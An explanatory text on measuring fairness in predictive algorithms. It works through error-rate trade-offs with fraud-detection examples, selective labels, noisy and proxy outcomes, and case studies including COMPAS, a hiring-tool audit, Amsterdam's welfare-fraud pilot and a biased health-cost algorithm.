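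Chouldechova also applied hypothetical sentences, based on Pennsylvania's guidelines, to the Broward County defendants. Average sentences were longer for Black defendants at every level of seriousness except the highest, where there were too few cases for a clear result. The pattern was similar when sentences rose gradually with the COMPAS score.

The formula holds whatever the base rates are, and it answers the objection that error rates are mere statistics. It assumes that the penalty depends only on the flag, which is rarely true when a judge can depart from the score. It also does not establish that people who would not reoffend are the right ones to compare. By the same reasoning, the gap in average penalty among all defendants is (maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × gap in selection rate. Choosing to compare people who would not reoffend, rather than all defendants, requires a moral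 judgement about who deserves to be spared.

### Who is owed what

Baumann and colleagues ask what claims and harms lie behind each criterion, which groups to compare, and what counts as a just distribution. Fairness requires equal FPRs if all honest people have equal claims, a false flag does the same harm in both groups, and justice means equal average harm. Equal opportunity in lending similarly assumes that a loan is equally valuable to everyone who would repay it.

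The choice of fairness criterion can depend on how much an error harms people in each group. Suppose being wrongly flagged for fraud costs an honest person £100 in group A but £200 in group B, where fewer people have savings to live on while their benefits are suspended. With an FPR of 0.20 in both groups, honest people lose an average of £20 in A and £40 in B. If A's FPR stayed at 0.20, equal losses would require an FPR of 0.10 in B. An evaluator could also give up equality as the goal and try to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, which avoids making the other group worse off just to close the gap.

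Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a cancer drug that cures patients but gives some of them severe side effects. In their example, an untreated patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses none. Treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. If minority patients are less likely to avoid side effects, treating equal shares of both groups could mean giving the drug to minority patients it would probably harm. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would lose 0.56 years on average with treatment and 0.4 without it.

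The purpose of the prediction also matters. The survey *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes several proposals that change what happens after someone is flagged as high risk. Harcourt argues that punishment should depend on what people have done, not on what they are likely to do. On that view, equal rates between groups would not justify punishing someone for a predicted crime. Mayson suggests treating high risk as a sign that a person needs support. The gaps would remain, but a false positive would then lead to unnecessary help instead of unnecessary detention.

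These proposals shift the dispute from formulas to harms and claims, which people also disagree about. The survey finds no consensus on which measure should have priority. But if an agency has to state its assumptions, critics can challenge specific ones, such as the £100 and £200 in the fraud example.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect decision-makers' interests, such as profit, more than those of disadvantaged groups. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, within and between groups. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. A gap in FPR, for instance, matters less if investigators clear wrongly flagged people within a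 day than if those people lose their benefits for months.

### How strong the evidence is

Hedden, Hellman and Long disagree about what fairness requires, but all three accept that a gap in error rates can be a sign of unfairness. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often unfair tools produce such a gap than fair ones do. When base rates are 0.50 and 0.20, a higher FPR in group A is weak evidence, because a carefully built tool with one threshold would often produce the same gap. When base rates and the spread of risk are similar in both groups, the gap deserves much more suspicion because there are fewer innocent explanations. Hedden similarly says that the strength of the evidence depends on base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

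A failure of calibration is usually more informative about unfairness than a gap in TPR, TNR, PPV or NPV, because differences in base rates do not by themselves cause miscalibration. But it may still result from a lack of data on one group rather than from prejudice.

Both agencies have an FPR of 0.40 in group A and 0.15 in group B, which is best treated as a reason to investigate. An auditor could test whether changing the recorded group changes the score, and look for other information that stands in for group. If income is the cause, the auditor could ask why incomes differ and whether unstable income is an acceptable reason to suspect someone of fraud. The auditor should also find out how much a fraud check harms an honest person in each group. The same investigation is worth doing when the rates are equal, because the second agency could have removed its gap by setting a harsher threshold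 for group B.

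## Why true outcomes are needed, and what can be known when only some are observed

Every gap in the fraud example so far depends on knowing who committed fraud. A real agency knows whom its tool flagged and each person's group, but it usually learns whether someone committed fraud only if it investigates them.

### What flags alone reveal

The original tool flags 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 320 of the 1,000 in group B. Many sets of true outcomes are consistent with these flags, including the three below.

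| True outcomes | Fraudsters in A: flagged, unflagged | Fraudsters in B: flagged, unflagged | TPR in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400, 100 | 160, 40 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| First alternative | 400, 100 | 80, 120 | 0.80 and 0.40 |
| Second alternative | 250, 250 | 160, 40 | 0.50 and 0.80 |

The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.32 in every row, and the base rates (how common fraud is in each group) don't change either. But the tool misses fraudsters equally often in both groups in the first row, more often in group B in the second, and more often in group A in the third. Knowing both rates for each group therefore would not show whether the tool misses fraudsters more often in one group. For each group, the auditor also needs to know how many flagged people and how many unflagged people are fraudsters.

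A calibrated score could supply both numbers without any investigation. With the earlier three-score tool, the scores of flagged people in group B sum to 162 expected fraudsters, and those of unflagged people sum to 38, so the TPR is 162 / 200 = 0.81. The same sums for group A give 0.96. But suppose that 10% of the people in B who score 0.05 are fraudsters. The tool then misses 76 fraudsters instead of 38, and B's TPR is 0.68. The scores and flags would be the same in both cases. To find the error, the agency would have to learn the true outcomes of some low-scoring people in B.

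### Audits of selection rates in hiring

Employers see how well the people they hire perform, but not how the people they rejected would have performed. Audits of hiring tools therefore often compare only selection rates, which can be calculated without outcomes. US regulators apply the 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, which checks whether each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. They call a failure adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant.

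In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 4.2 million job applications screened by one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model for each position then recommends each applicant or not, and employers are unlikely to consider anyone it does not recommend.

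Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions with enough data, and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants in those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

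Pooling data across positions can hide such gaps, because a tool that often recommends a group for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs may look balanced overall. Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately, and note that the official guidance on New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to pool the data.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, says that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions with an adverse impact on their group. In the study, these percentages are shares of applications, and the shares of applicants are 31% and 19%.

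The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. But it did not measure how suitable applicants were, how well the models picked good employees or whom employers hired. So it cannot show whether the models rejected good Black candidates more often than good White ones, or whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. The vendor's training data would not show this either, because they compare current employees with random game players, not with people who did the job badly.

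Adverse impact can be enough to start a legal investigation, but it does not prove that error rates differ between groups. The original fraud tool, which satisfies equalised odds, would fail the four-fifths rule because its ratio is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64.

### When decisions determine which outcomes are seen

Often the true outcomes are known for some people but not others, and the decision itself makes the difference. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes this situation in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that person. With the fraud tool, it would arise as follows:

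1. The tool flags 500 people in A and 320 in B.
2. The agency checks all of them and nobody else, and finds 400 fraudsters in A and 160 in B.
3. It now knows the PPVs, 0.80 and 0.50. It also knows that the tool wrongly flagged 10% of all the people in A and 16% of those in B.
4. It knows nothing about the others. The tool may have missed anywhere from 0 to 500 fraudsters in A, and from 0 to 680 in B.

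| Rate | Possible values in A | Possible values in B |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| NPV | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| TPR | 0.44 to 1 | 0.19 to 1 |
| TNR | 0 to 0.83 | 0 to 0.81 |
| Base rate | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.16 to 0.84 |

The lowest possible TPR in A, for example, is 400 / 900, which would require all 500 unflagged people to be fraudsters. A's TPR minus B's could be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.81. We can reasonably assume that the tool does no worse than picking names at random, which means that each group's TPR is at least its selection rate. But that only narrows the range to between −0.50 and 0.68.

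Leaving unchecked people out of the data makes things worse, because everyone who remains was flagged and the TPR is therefore 1 in both groups (400 / 400 in A and 160 / 160 in B). *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a TPR gap calculated this way is always zero, whatever the true gap. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls learning only from accepted people the "naive solution".

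The mistake is harder to spot when an agency tests a new tool on people whom an old one flagged. As D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, evaluators of a new system often have only data collected under the system they want to improve. The new tool's TPR may look high in such data because the tool finds the same kinds of fraud as the old one, and the data don't include fraud that both miss.

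In lending, if default is the positive outcome, the situation is reversed. The lender refuses the people it flags, so it sees repayment only among the people it doesn't flag. With the counts from the original fraud table, it would know that 100 of the 500 approved borrowers in A and 40 of the 680 in B defaulted. The NPVs would be 0.80 and 0.94, but the PPVs could be anything from 0 to 1. The TPR could be anything up to 0.83 in A and 0.89 in B, and the TNR could be as low as 0.44 in A and 0.67 in B.

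Some unobserved outcomes can still be discovered. An unflagged fraudster has already committed fraud, so the agency could still find it. A refused loan applicant, however, never has a loan to repay, so whether they would have repaid it is hypothetical. Bail is similar, except that the outcome depends on more than the judge's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge sets bail and the defendant may or may not be able to pay it. Anyone who stays in jail cannot fail to appear, so the outcomes a court observes depend partly on what defendants can afford.

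### Checking a sample, or filling in the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged people. If the agency checked 100 in each group, it would expect to find about 20 fraudsters in A and 6 in B. Scaling these rates up to all unflagged people gives about 100 missed fraudsters in A and 41 in B, and a TPR of 0.80 in both. The method needs only a random sample and checks that reliably uncover fraud. In a sample this small, however, finding a few more or fewer fraudsters would noticeably change B's estimate.

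However, about 174 honest people would be checked even though the tool gave no reason to check them. A lender would have to approve some applicants it expects to default, and a court would have to release some defendants it considers dangerous.

Without such a sample, an analyst can assume that people with the same recorded data have the same chance of fraud whether or not anyone checked them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that under this assumption one can work out exactly which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable, provided that everyone had some chance of being observed. The fraud tool fails that condition because it flags everyone above the threshold and nobody below it. Human decisions are less rigid, but a judge may act on unrecorded impressions from a hearing, so released and detained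 defendants with identical files may differ in risk.

Another option is to fill in missing outcomes where experts' decisions are consistent, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes. In fraud work, that could mean recording a file as honest if every investigator would have passed over it. But if the investigators share a blind spot, the filled-in outcomes will reflect it too.

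A model can also guess the missing outcomes, but its errors change the measured gap. For the TPR, the result of Valdrighi and colleagues amounts to

measured TPR = true TPR × true base rate / base rate after filling in.

If a model predicted that 68 of the unflagged people in B were fraudsters, instead of 40, B's estimated base rate would be 0.228 and its estimated TPR would fall from 0.80 to 0.70. An audit would then report a gap that does not exist. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap.

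### Using decision-makers who differ in leniency

Some decision-makers reveal more outcomes than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method they call contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter one releases 700 of 1,000. To test an algorithm, a researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 200 whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are known, so the researcher can compare how many of them failed to appear with how many of the stricter judge's 700 did.

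The comparison is fair only if both judges received similar cases, which is plausible where courts assign cases almost at random. It also ignores the possibility that the algorithm would have released some of the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic. Contraction estimates a failure rate at a given release rate, not a TPR or an FPR.

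In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) come closer to measuring those rates. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If cases are assigned at random, the misconduct rate among that judge's released defendants is close to the base rate for all defendants. No such judge exists in their data, so they extrapolate from the judges with the highest release rates.

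For fraud checks, the equivalent is an investigator who opens nearly every file. Suppose the agency assigns group B's files to investigators at random. One investigator opens 80% of them and finds fraud in 24% of those opened, and another opens 90% and finds it in 22%. A straight line through these figures gives 20% for an investigator who opens every file, or 200 fraudsters per 1,000 people. The agency already knows that the tool catches 160 fraudsters per 1,000 people, so the TPR is 160 / 200 = 0.80.

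The straight line is an assumption. The second investigator's figures show 198 fraudsters per 1,000 people, but the 100 unopened files could contain from 0 to 100 more. Without that assumption, the TPR could be anything from 0.54 to 0.81.

Arnold and colleagues applied their method to bail decisions in New York City. A conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than it gave White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Kleinberg's balance conditions rule out such a gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers removed racial differences in the inputs among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for missing outcomes also made predictions more accurate.

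### Bounds when hidden differences are limited

An auditor who cannot justify a single estimate can still report a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives a method for calculating one. The analyst sets a limit on how much the chance of a positive outcome differs between selected and unselected people with the same recorded data, then calculates the highest and lowest TPR, FPR or other measure compatible with that limit. The limit can come from differences between decision-makers, or from a related outcome known for everyone, such as default on other loans.

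In the fraud tool example, suppose a model estimates that 10% of unflagged people in each group are fraudsters, which gives TPRs of 0.89 in A and 0.70 in B. If the true shares could differ from that estimate by up to 5.5 percentage points, they might be 15.5% in A and 4.5% in B, and both TPRs would be 0.84. Errors of 5.5 points are therefore just large enough to remove the gap, and the auditor can ask whether errors that large are plausible. Here they are, since the true shares are 20% and 6% and there is no gap.

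Rambachan and colleagues call this the "breakdown" level. They used it on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden differences suggested that a credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. The breakdown level turns a vague worry about missing data into a specific claim that people who know the lending process can judge, though it does not prove or disprove such a gap.

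Some questions can be answered without assuming any limit on hidden differences. Liu and colleagues judge a tool by its accuracy in each group and its gap in selection rates. In some cases, the observed data show that a particular alternative would be more accurate for both groups without widening that gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could help a regulator who wants to know whether a less discriminatory tool exists. The result doesn't apply to gaps in TPR or FPR, because its fairness measure is the selection rate.

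### Outcomes that the decision changes

A decision can also change the outcome itself. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, give the example of a model that predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Anyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend.

Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without help. The model flags exactly those 80 students, and 30 of the flagged boys get a tutor and pass. Only ten boys now fail, and 30 of the 90 boys who pass were flagged, so the FPR is 0.33 for boys and 0 for girls. The PPV is 0.25 for boys and 1 for girls. An audit of the observed results would show large gaps, although the model made no mistakes about who needed help.

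Coston and colleagues therefore define the rates by what would happen without the intervention. The TPR, for instance, becomes the share of students who would fail without a tutor whom the model flags. Estimating it requires three assumptions:

- Each person's observed outcome is the one that follows from the decision that person received, and decisions about other people do not affect it.
- The data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome without intervention.
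- Everyone had some chance of receiving no intervention.

The data cannot confirm the second assumption. The method starts with a model's prediction of each person's outcome without intervention. For people who received no intervention, it then adds the difference between the actual outcome and the prediction, giving more weight to those who had been likely to receive one. The correction for someone who had a 25% chance of no intervention counts four times. If the assumption holds, the estimate is sound as long as either the model of outcomes or the model of past decisions is right, so the researchers call it "doubly robust".

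One test of doubly robust estimation used more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and the outcome is whether someone reports the family again within six months. A standard model looked better on observed outcomes than a model trained to predict the risk of another report if staff did not investigate. The second model also looked poorly calibrated by race, because staff were more likely to investigate calls about Black families, and investigation reduced the risk of another report. The doubly robust estimates reversed both findings.

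Later decisions by social workers support the reversal. If the models had selected calls for investigation at the same rate as staff did, the standard model would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which social workers later removed a child from home. The other model would have screened in 73% of them.

Equalising observed error rates between groups can create a gap in the error rates that matter. In simulated data, Coston and colleagues started with a model whose average error for people who would have a bad outcome without treatment was 0.50 in both groups. Adjusting its scores to equalise the observed rates raised that error to 0.58 in the group that received more treatment and to 0.64 in the group that received less.

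### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam built a tool called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analyzed it in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The tool used 15 data points, none explicitly about gender or race, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

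The city trained the model only on people staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

For a first test, the city ran the tool on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications to separate true from false positives, with no consequences for the applicants. An unflagged application counted as a true negative if caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate it. The city therefore had much better evidence about flagged people than about unflagged ones.

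The first four rows of the table are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the tool, with the false discovery rate converted to PPV. The last two rows are calculated from those figures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| FPR | 26% | 44% |
| PPV | 60% | 67% |
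| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| TPR | 44% | 59% |

The pattern resembles the COMPAS dispute. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants, but flags for non-Dutch applicants were slightly more often correct. The base rates are far above the 7% rate at which staff normally flagged people, so the PPVs in particular may not apply to ordinary applicants.

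The city chose to equalise the second measure in the table because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Unlike the FPR, this measure requires true outcomes only for flagged people, which is a practical advantage. But it equals the FPR multiplied by the share of negatives, so a group with few negatives can have a low figure even if the tool flags most of those negatives. Here the gap looks smaller on this measure, with a ratio of 1.3 compared with 1.7 for the FPR.

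To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training cases. Among applicants who warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for all other applicants. On the test data, the share of people wrongly flagged was then almost the same in both groups.

The city next used the tool on all incoming applications in a live pilot in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives April to July. The gap reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The tool also led to more investigations and was not much better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city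 shelved it in November 2023.

The cause of the reversal is unclear. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the gap changed direction. A more accurate tool can narrow several gaps together even when base rates differ, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing the gap in FPR will then always widen the gap in another measure.

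The pilot left the rates for unflagged people uncertain. According to the Algorithm Register, ordinary staff handled unflagged applications and could still refer them for investigation, so a missed case was found only if someone became suspicious. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so even the outcomes for flagged people depended on judgement.

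## When the recorded outcome is not the true one

In Amsterdam, the city knew which applications nobody had investigated. But when a recorded outcome is wrong, the auditor sees no sign of it in the data. A fraudster whom the agency never caught is recorded as honest and counts as a negative in every rate.

Some recording errors are random, such as when a clerk ticks the wrong box. Others are more common in one group, perhaps because investigators in the district where most of group A live have less time for each case. A record can also be accurate but measure the wrong outcome. For example, a court file may correctly show that the police arrested someone, when the question is whether that person committed an offence.

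### Half of one group's fraud goes unrecorded

Suppose the agency records only half of group A's fraudsters, and the flag doesn't affect which half. Its records for group B are correct. In A, 200 true positives now look like false positives, and 50 false negatives look like true negatives.

| | Group A, true | Group A, recorded | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 200 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 50 | 40 |
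| False positives | 100 | 300 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 450 | 640 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| NPV | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

An auditor would wrongly conclude that the tool flags honest people in A twice as often as honest people in B, and that its flags are less reliable in A. The true FPRs are equal, and the true PPV is 0.30 higher in A, although the recorded PPV is 0.10 higher in B.

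The measured TPR is still correct because the recorded fraudsters are a random half of all A's fraudsters. The measured PPV halves because half of the correct flags are counted as false positives. In general, if the agency records a share r of a group's fraudsters regardless of the flag, the measured PPV is r times the true one. The measured FPR rises because A's 750 recorded negatives consist of 500 honest people, of whom the tool flags 20%, and 250 fraudsters, of whom it flags 80%.

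If the agency moved to the stricter threshold on A's ROC curve to close the false gap, it would create a real one. At that threshold, A's true FPR is 0.05 and its TPR is 0.50, so its recorded FPR would be (25 + 125) / 750 = 0.20, the same as B's at the original threshold. The agency could then report equal FPRs, even though it flagged honest people in B at four times the rate of honest people in A.

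Even errors that are equally common in both groups can produce a gap. If the agency misses half of the fraud in B as well, both TPRs are still 0.80, but the measured FPRs are 0.40 in A and 0.27 in B. Fraud is more common in A, so missed fraudsters make up a larger share of its recorded negatives.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if recording errors are equally common in every group, a tool that satisfies equalised odds on the recorded outcomes also has equal true TPRs. The proof assumes that the tool's predictions give no information about the true outcome beyond what the records contain. The fraud tool doesn't meet this assumption, because among people in A recorded as honest, two-thirds of those flagged are really fraudsters, compared with a ninth of those not flagged. The paper also warns that when error rates differ between groups, training a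 tool to be fair on faulty records can give a false impression of fairness.

### When the flag affects the record

Agencies often watch flagged people more closely. Suppose the agency records all the fraud by flagged people in A, but only half of the fraud by unflagged people in A. The measured TPR in A rises to 400 / 450 = 0.89, so the tool seems to catch a larger share of fraudsters in A than in B. If the same thing happens in B, both measured TPRs are 0.89, so the false gap disappears, but the tool looks better than it is in both groups.

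The opposite can happen if the agency lets flagged people repay the money without a formal finding of fraud. The fraudsters missing from the records are then mostly people the tool flagged, so the tool looks worse than it is.

The table compares these cases. Each cell gives the measured rate in A, then in B.

| Error in the records | TPR | FPR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.94 |
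| Half of all fraudsters missing in both groups | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.25 | 0.90, 0.97 |
| Half of A's fraudsters missing | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.94 |
| Half of A's unflagged fraudsters missing | 0.89, 0.80 | 0.18, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.94 |
| Half of A's flagged fraudsters missing | 0.67, 0.80 | 0.43, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.94 |
| A tenth of honest people in both groups recorded as fraudsters | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.82, 0.55 | 0.72, 0.85 |

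If recording errors are unrelated to the flag, TPR stays correct when the agency records some fraudsters as honest, because it uses only recorded positives. Under the same condition, FPR stays correct when the agency records some honest people as fraudsters, because it uses only recorded negatives. PPV uses only flagged people, so it stays correct when all the errors concern unflagged people, and NPV stays correct when all the errors concern flagged people.

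No rate is correct in every row, because recording errors that are unrelated to the flag affect both flagged and unflagged people. The auditor also cannot tell from the records which row applies. A file with half of A's fraudsters missing looks the same as a complete file for a group with less fraud and a less accurate tool.

### Arrest as a record of offending

Barenstein's correction to the COMPAS data removed people who did not belong in the file. For those who remained, the data still record arrests, whereas a court wants to know who will reoffend. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some defendants with no new arrest therefore probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, comparing the groups' error rates or predictive values may be misleading.

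These are percentages of crimes, not of people, so they don't measure how many reoffenders are missing from the data. For example, someone who commits three property crimes, each with an independent 19.4% chance of being solved, has a 48% chance of being caught at least once.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, report that the likely bias depends on the offence. The limited evidence suggests that differences in policing have little effect on arrests for violent crime. For drug crime, surveys suggest that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

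Nobody knows how many reoffenders escape arrest, so the researchers ask how many it would take to change a conclusion. They call these people hidden recidivists. To keep the method simple, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants are correct. The hidden White reoffenders can then stand for the extra share that police miss among White offenders. If a group has h hidden reoffenders, its true FPR must lie between

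(FP − h) / (FP + TN − h) and FP / (FP + TN − h).

The lower limit applies if the tool flagged all the hidden reoffenders, and the upper limit if it flagged none. Similar limits hold for the other rates.

The method can test the argument that COMPAS has unequal error rates only because base rates differ. In ProPublica's original data, the true base rates would be equal if another 12% of White defendants had reoffended without being caught. The last column shows the results of applying the formulas to ProPublica's counts.

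| | Black defendants | White defendants, recorded | White defendants, with 12% hidden reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

White defendants would still have a lower FPR and a higher FNR than Black defendants, no matter which White defendants were the hidden reoffenders. Hidden reoffending cannot narrow both gaps at once, because it would narrow the FPR gap only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the FNR gap only if it had flagged more than 52%. If it had flagged between 23% and 52% of them, both true gaps would be wider than the recorded ones.

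Findings on calibration are much more fragile. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of whether Black and White defendants with the same score, from 1 to 10, reoffend at the same rate. But Fogliato and colleagues show that it would fail if 20 White defendants with a score of 8, fewer than 1% of White defendants, had reoffended without it being recorded. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be unrecorded, it would take 30 unrecorded White reoffenders for COMPAS to fail the test.

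Putting all 20 at the score where the groups already differ most is a worst case. Also, failing a significance test does not mean the difference is large. A second test, based on regression, gives less extreme figures. COMPAS could fail it if 4% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, and would fail it at about 7% regardless of their scores.

Undetected reoffending could also make an unbiased tool look biased. A tool built with data from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission overestimated the risk of rearrest for White offenders. If police had failed to arrest 6.9% of White reoffenders, the tool could have been calibrated for reoffending, and correcting its scores to match arrests would have introduced a bias.

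The bounds are wide because the researchers assume very little about who escapes arrest. They suggest that studies of self-reported offending and wrongful arrests could justify narrower bounds. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) counts their work among the earliest sensitivity analyses in fair machine learning, and applies the approach to selection bias as well as to proxy outcomes.

### Cost as a record of health need

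A proxy can cause serious bias even if every entry in the data is correct. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. The programmes are meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much a patient's care will cost in the next year. It uses the previous year's insurance claims but not race.

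The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration. The researchers compared the scores with patients' actual costs and health.

| | Black patients | White patients |
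|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was close to calibrated within groups when judged against cost, but not when judged against health, because Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. Medical tests supported this finding, showing, for example, that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Infra-marginality does not affect this comparison, because it is between patients with the same score.

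The two results are consistent because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients.

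A check against cost could not have revealed this, because the algorithm had been trained to predict cost. Training for accuracy tends to produce calibration within groups, so the check showed that the training had worked, but not that cost was a fair measure of need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity test, because it is a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

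The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, except that each predicted a different outcome, to see how much the choice of outcome mattered.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
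| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%. The study's best-known result is a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in a simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm would know in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new algorithm could achieve.

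Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may have unrecorded illnesses.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores.

### What followed the health study

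The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* later found a similar pattern with a different metric. Black and White patients in the high-risk group differed significantly on it when the group was selected by predicted cost, but not when it was selected by predicted chronic conditions.

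Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still described cost predictions as predictions of health needs. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes a related problem in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The formula for paying Medicare Advantage plans, which cover more than half of the people in Medicare, predicts spending from historical data, and this can perpetuate past inequalities.

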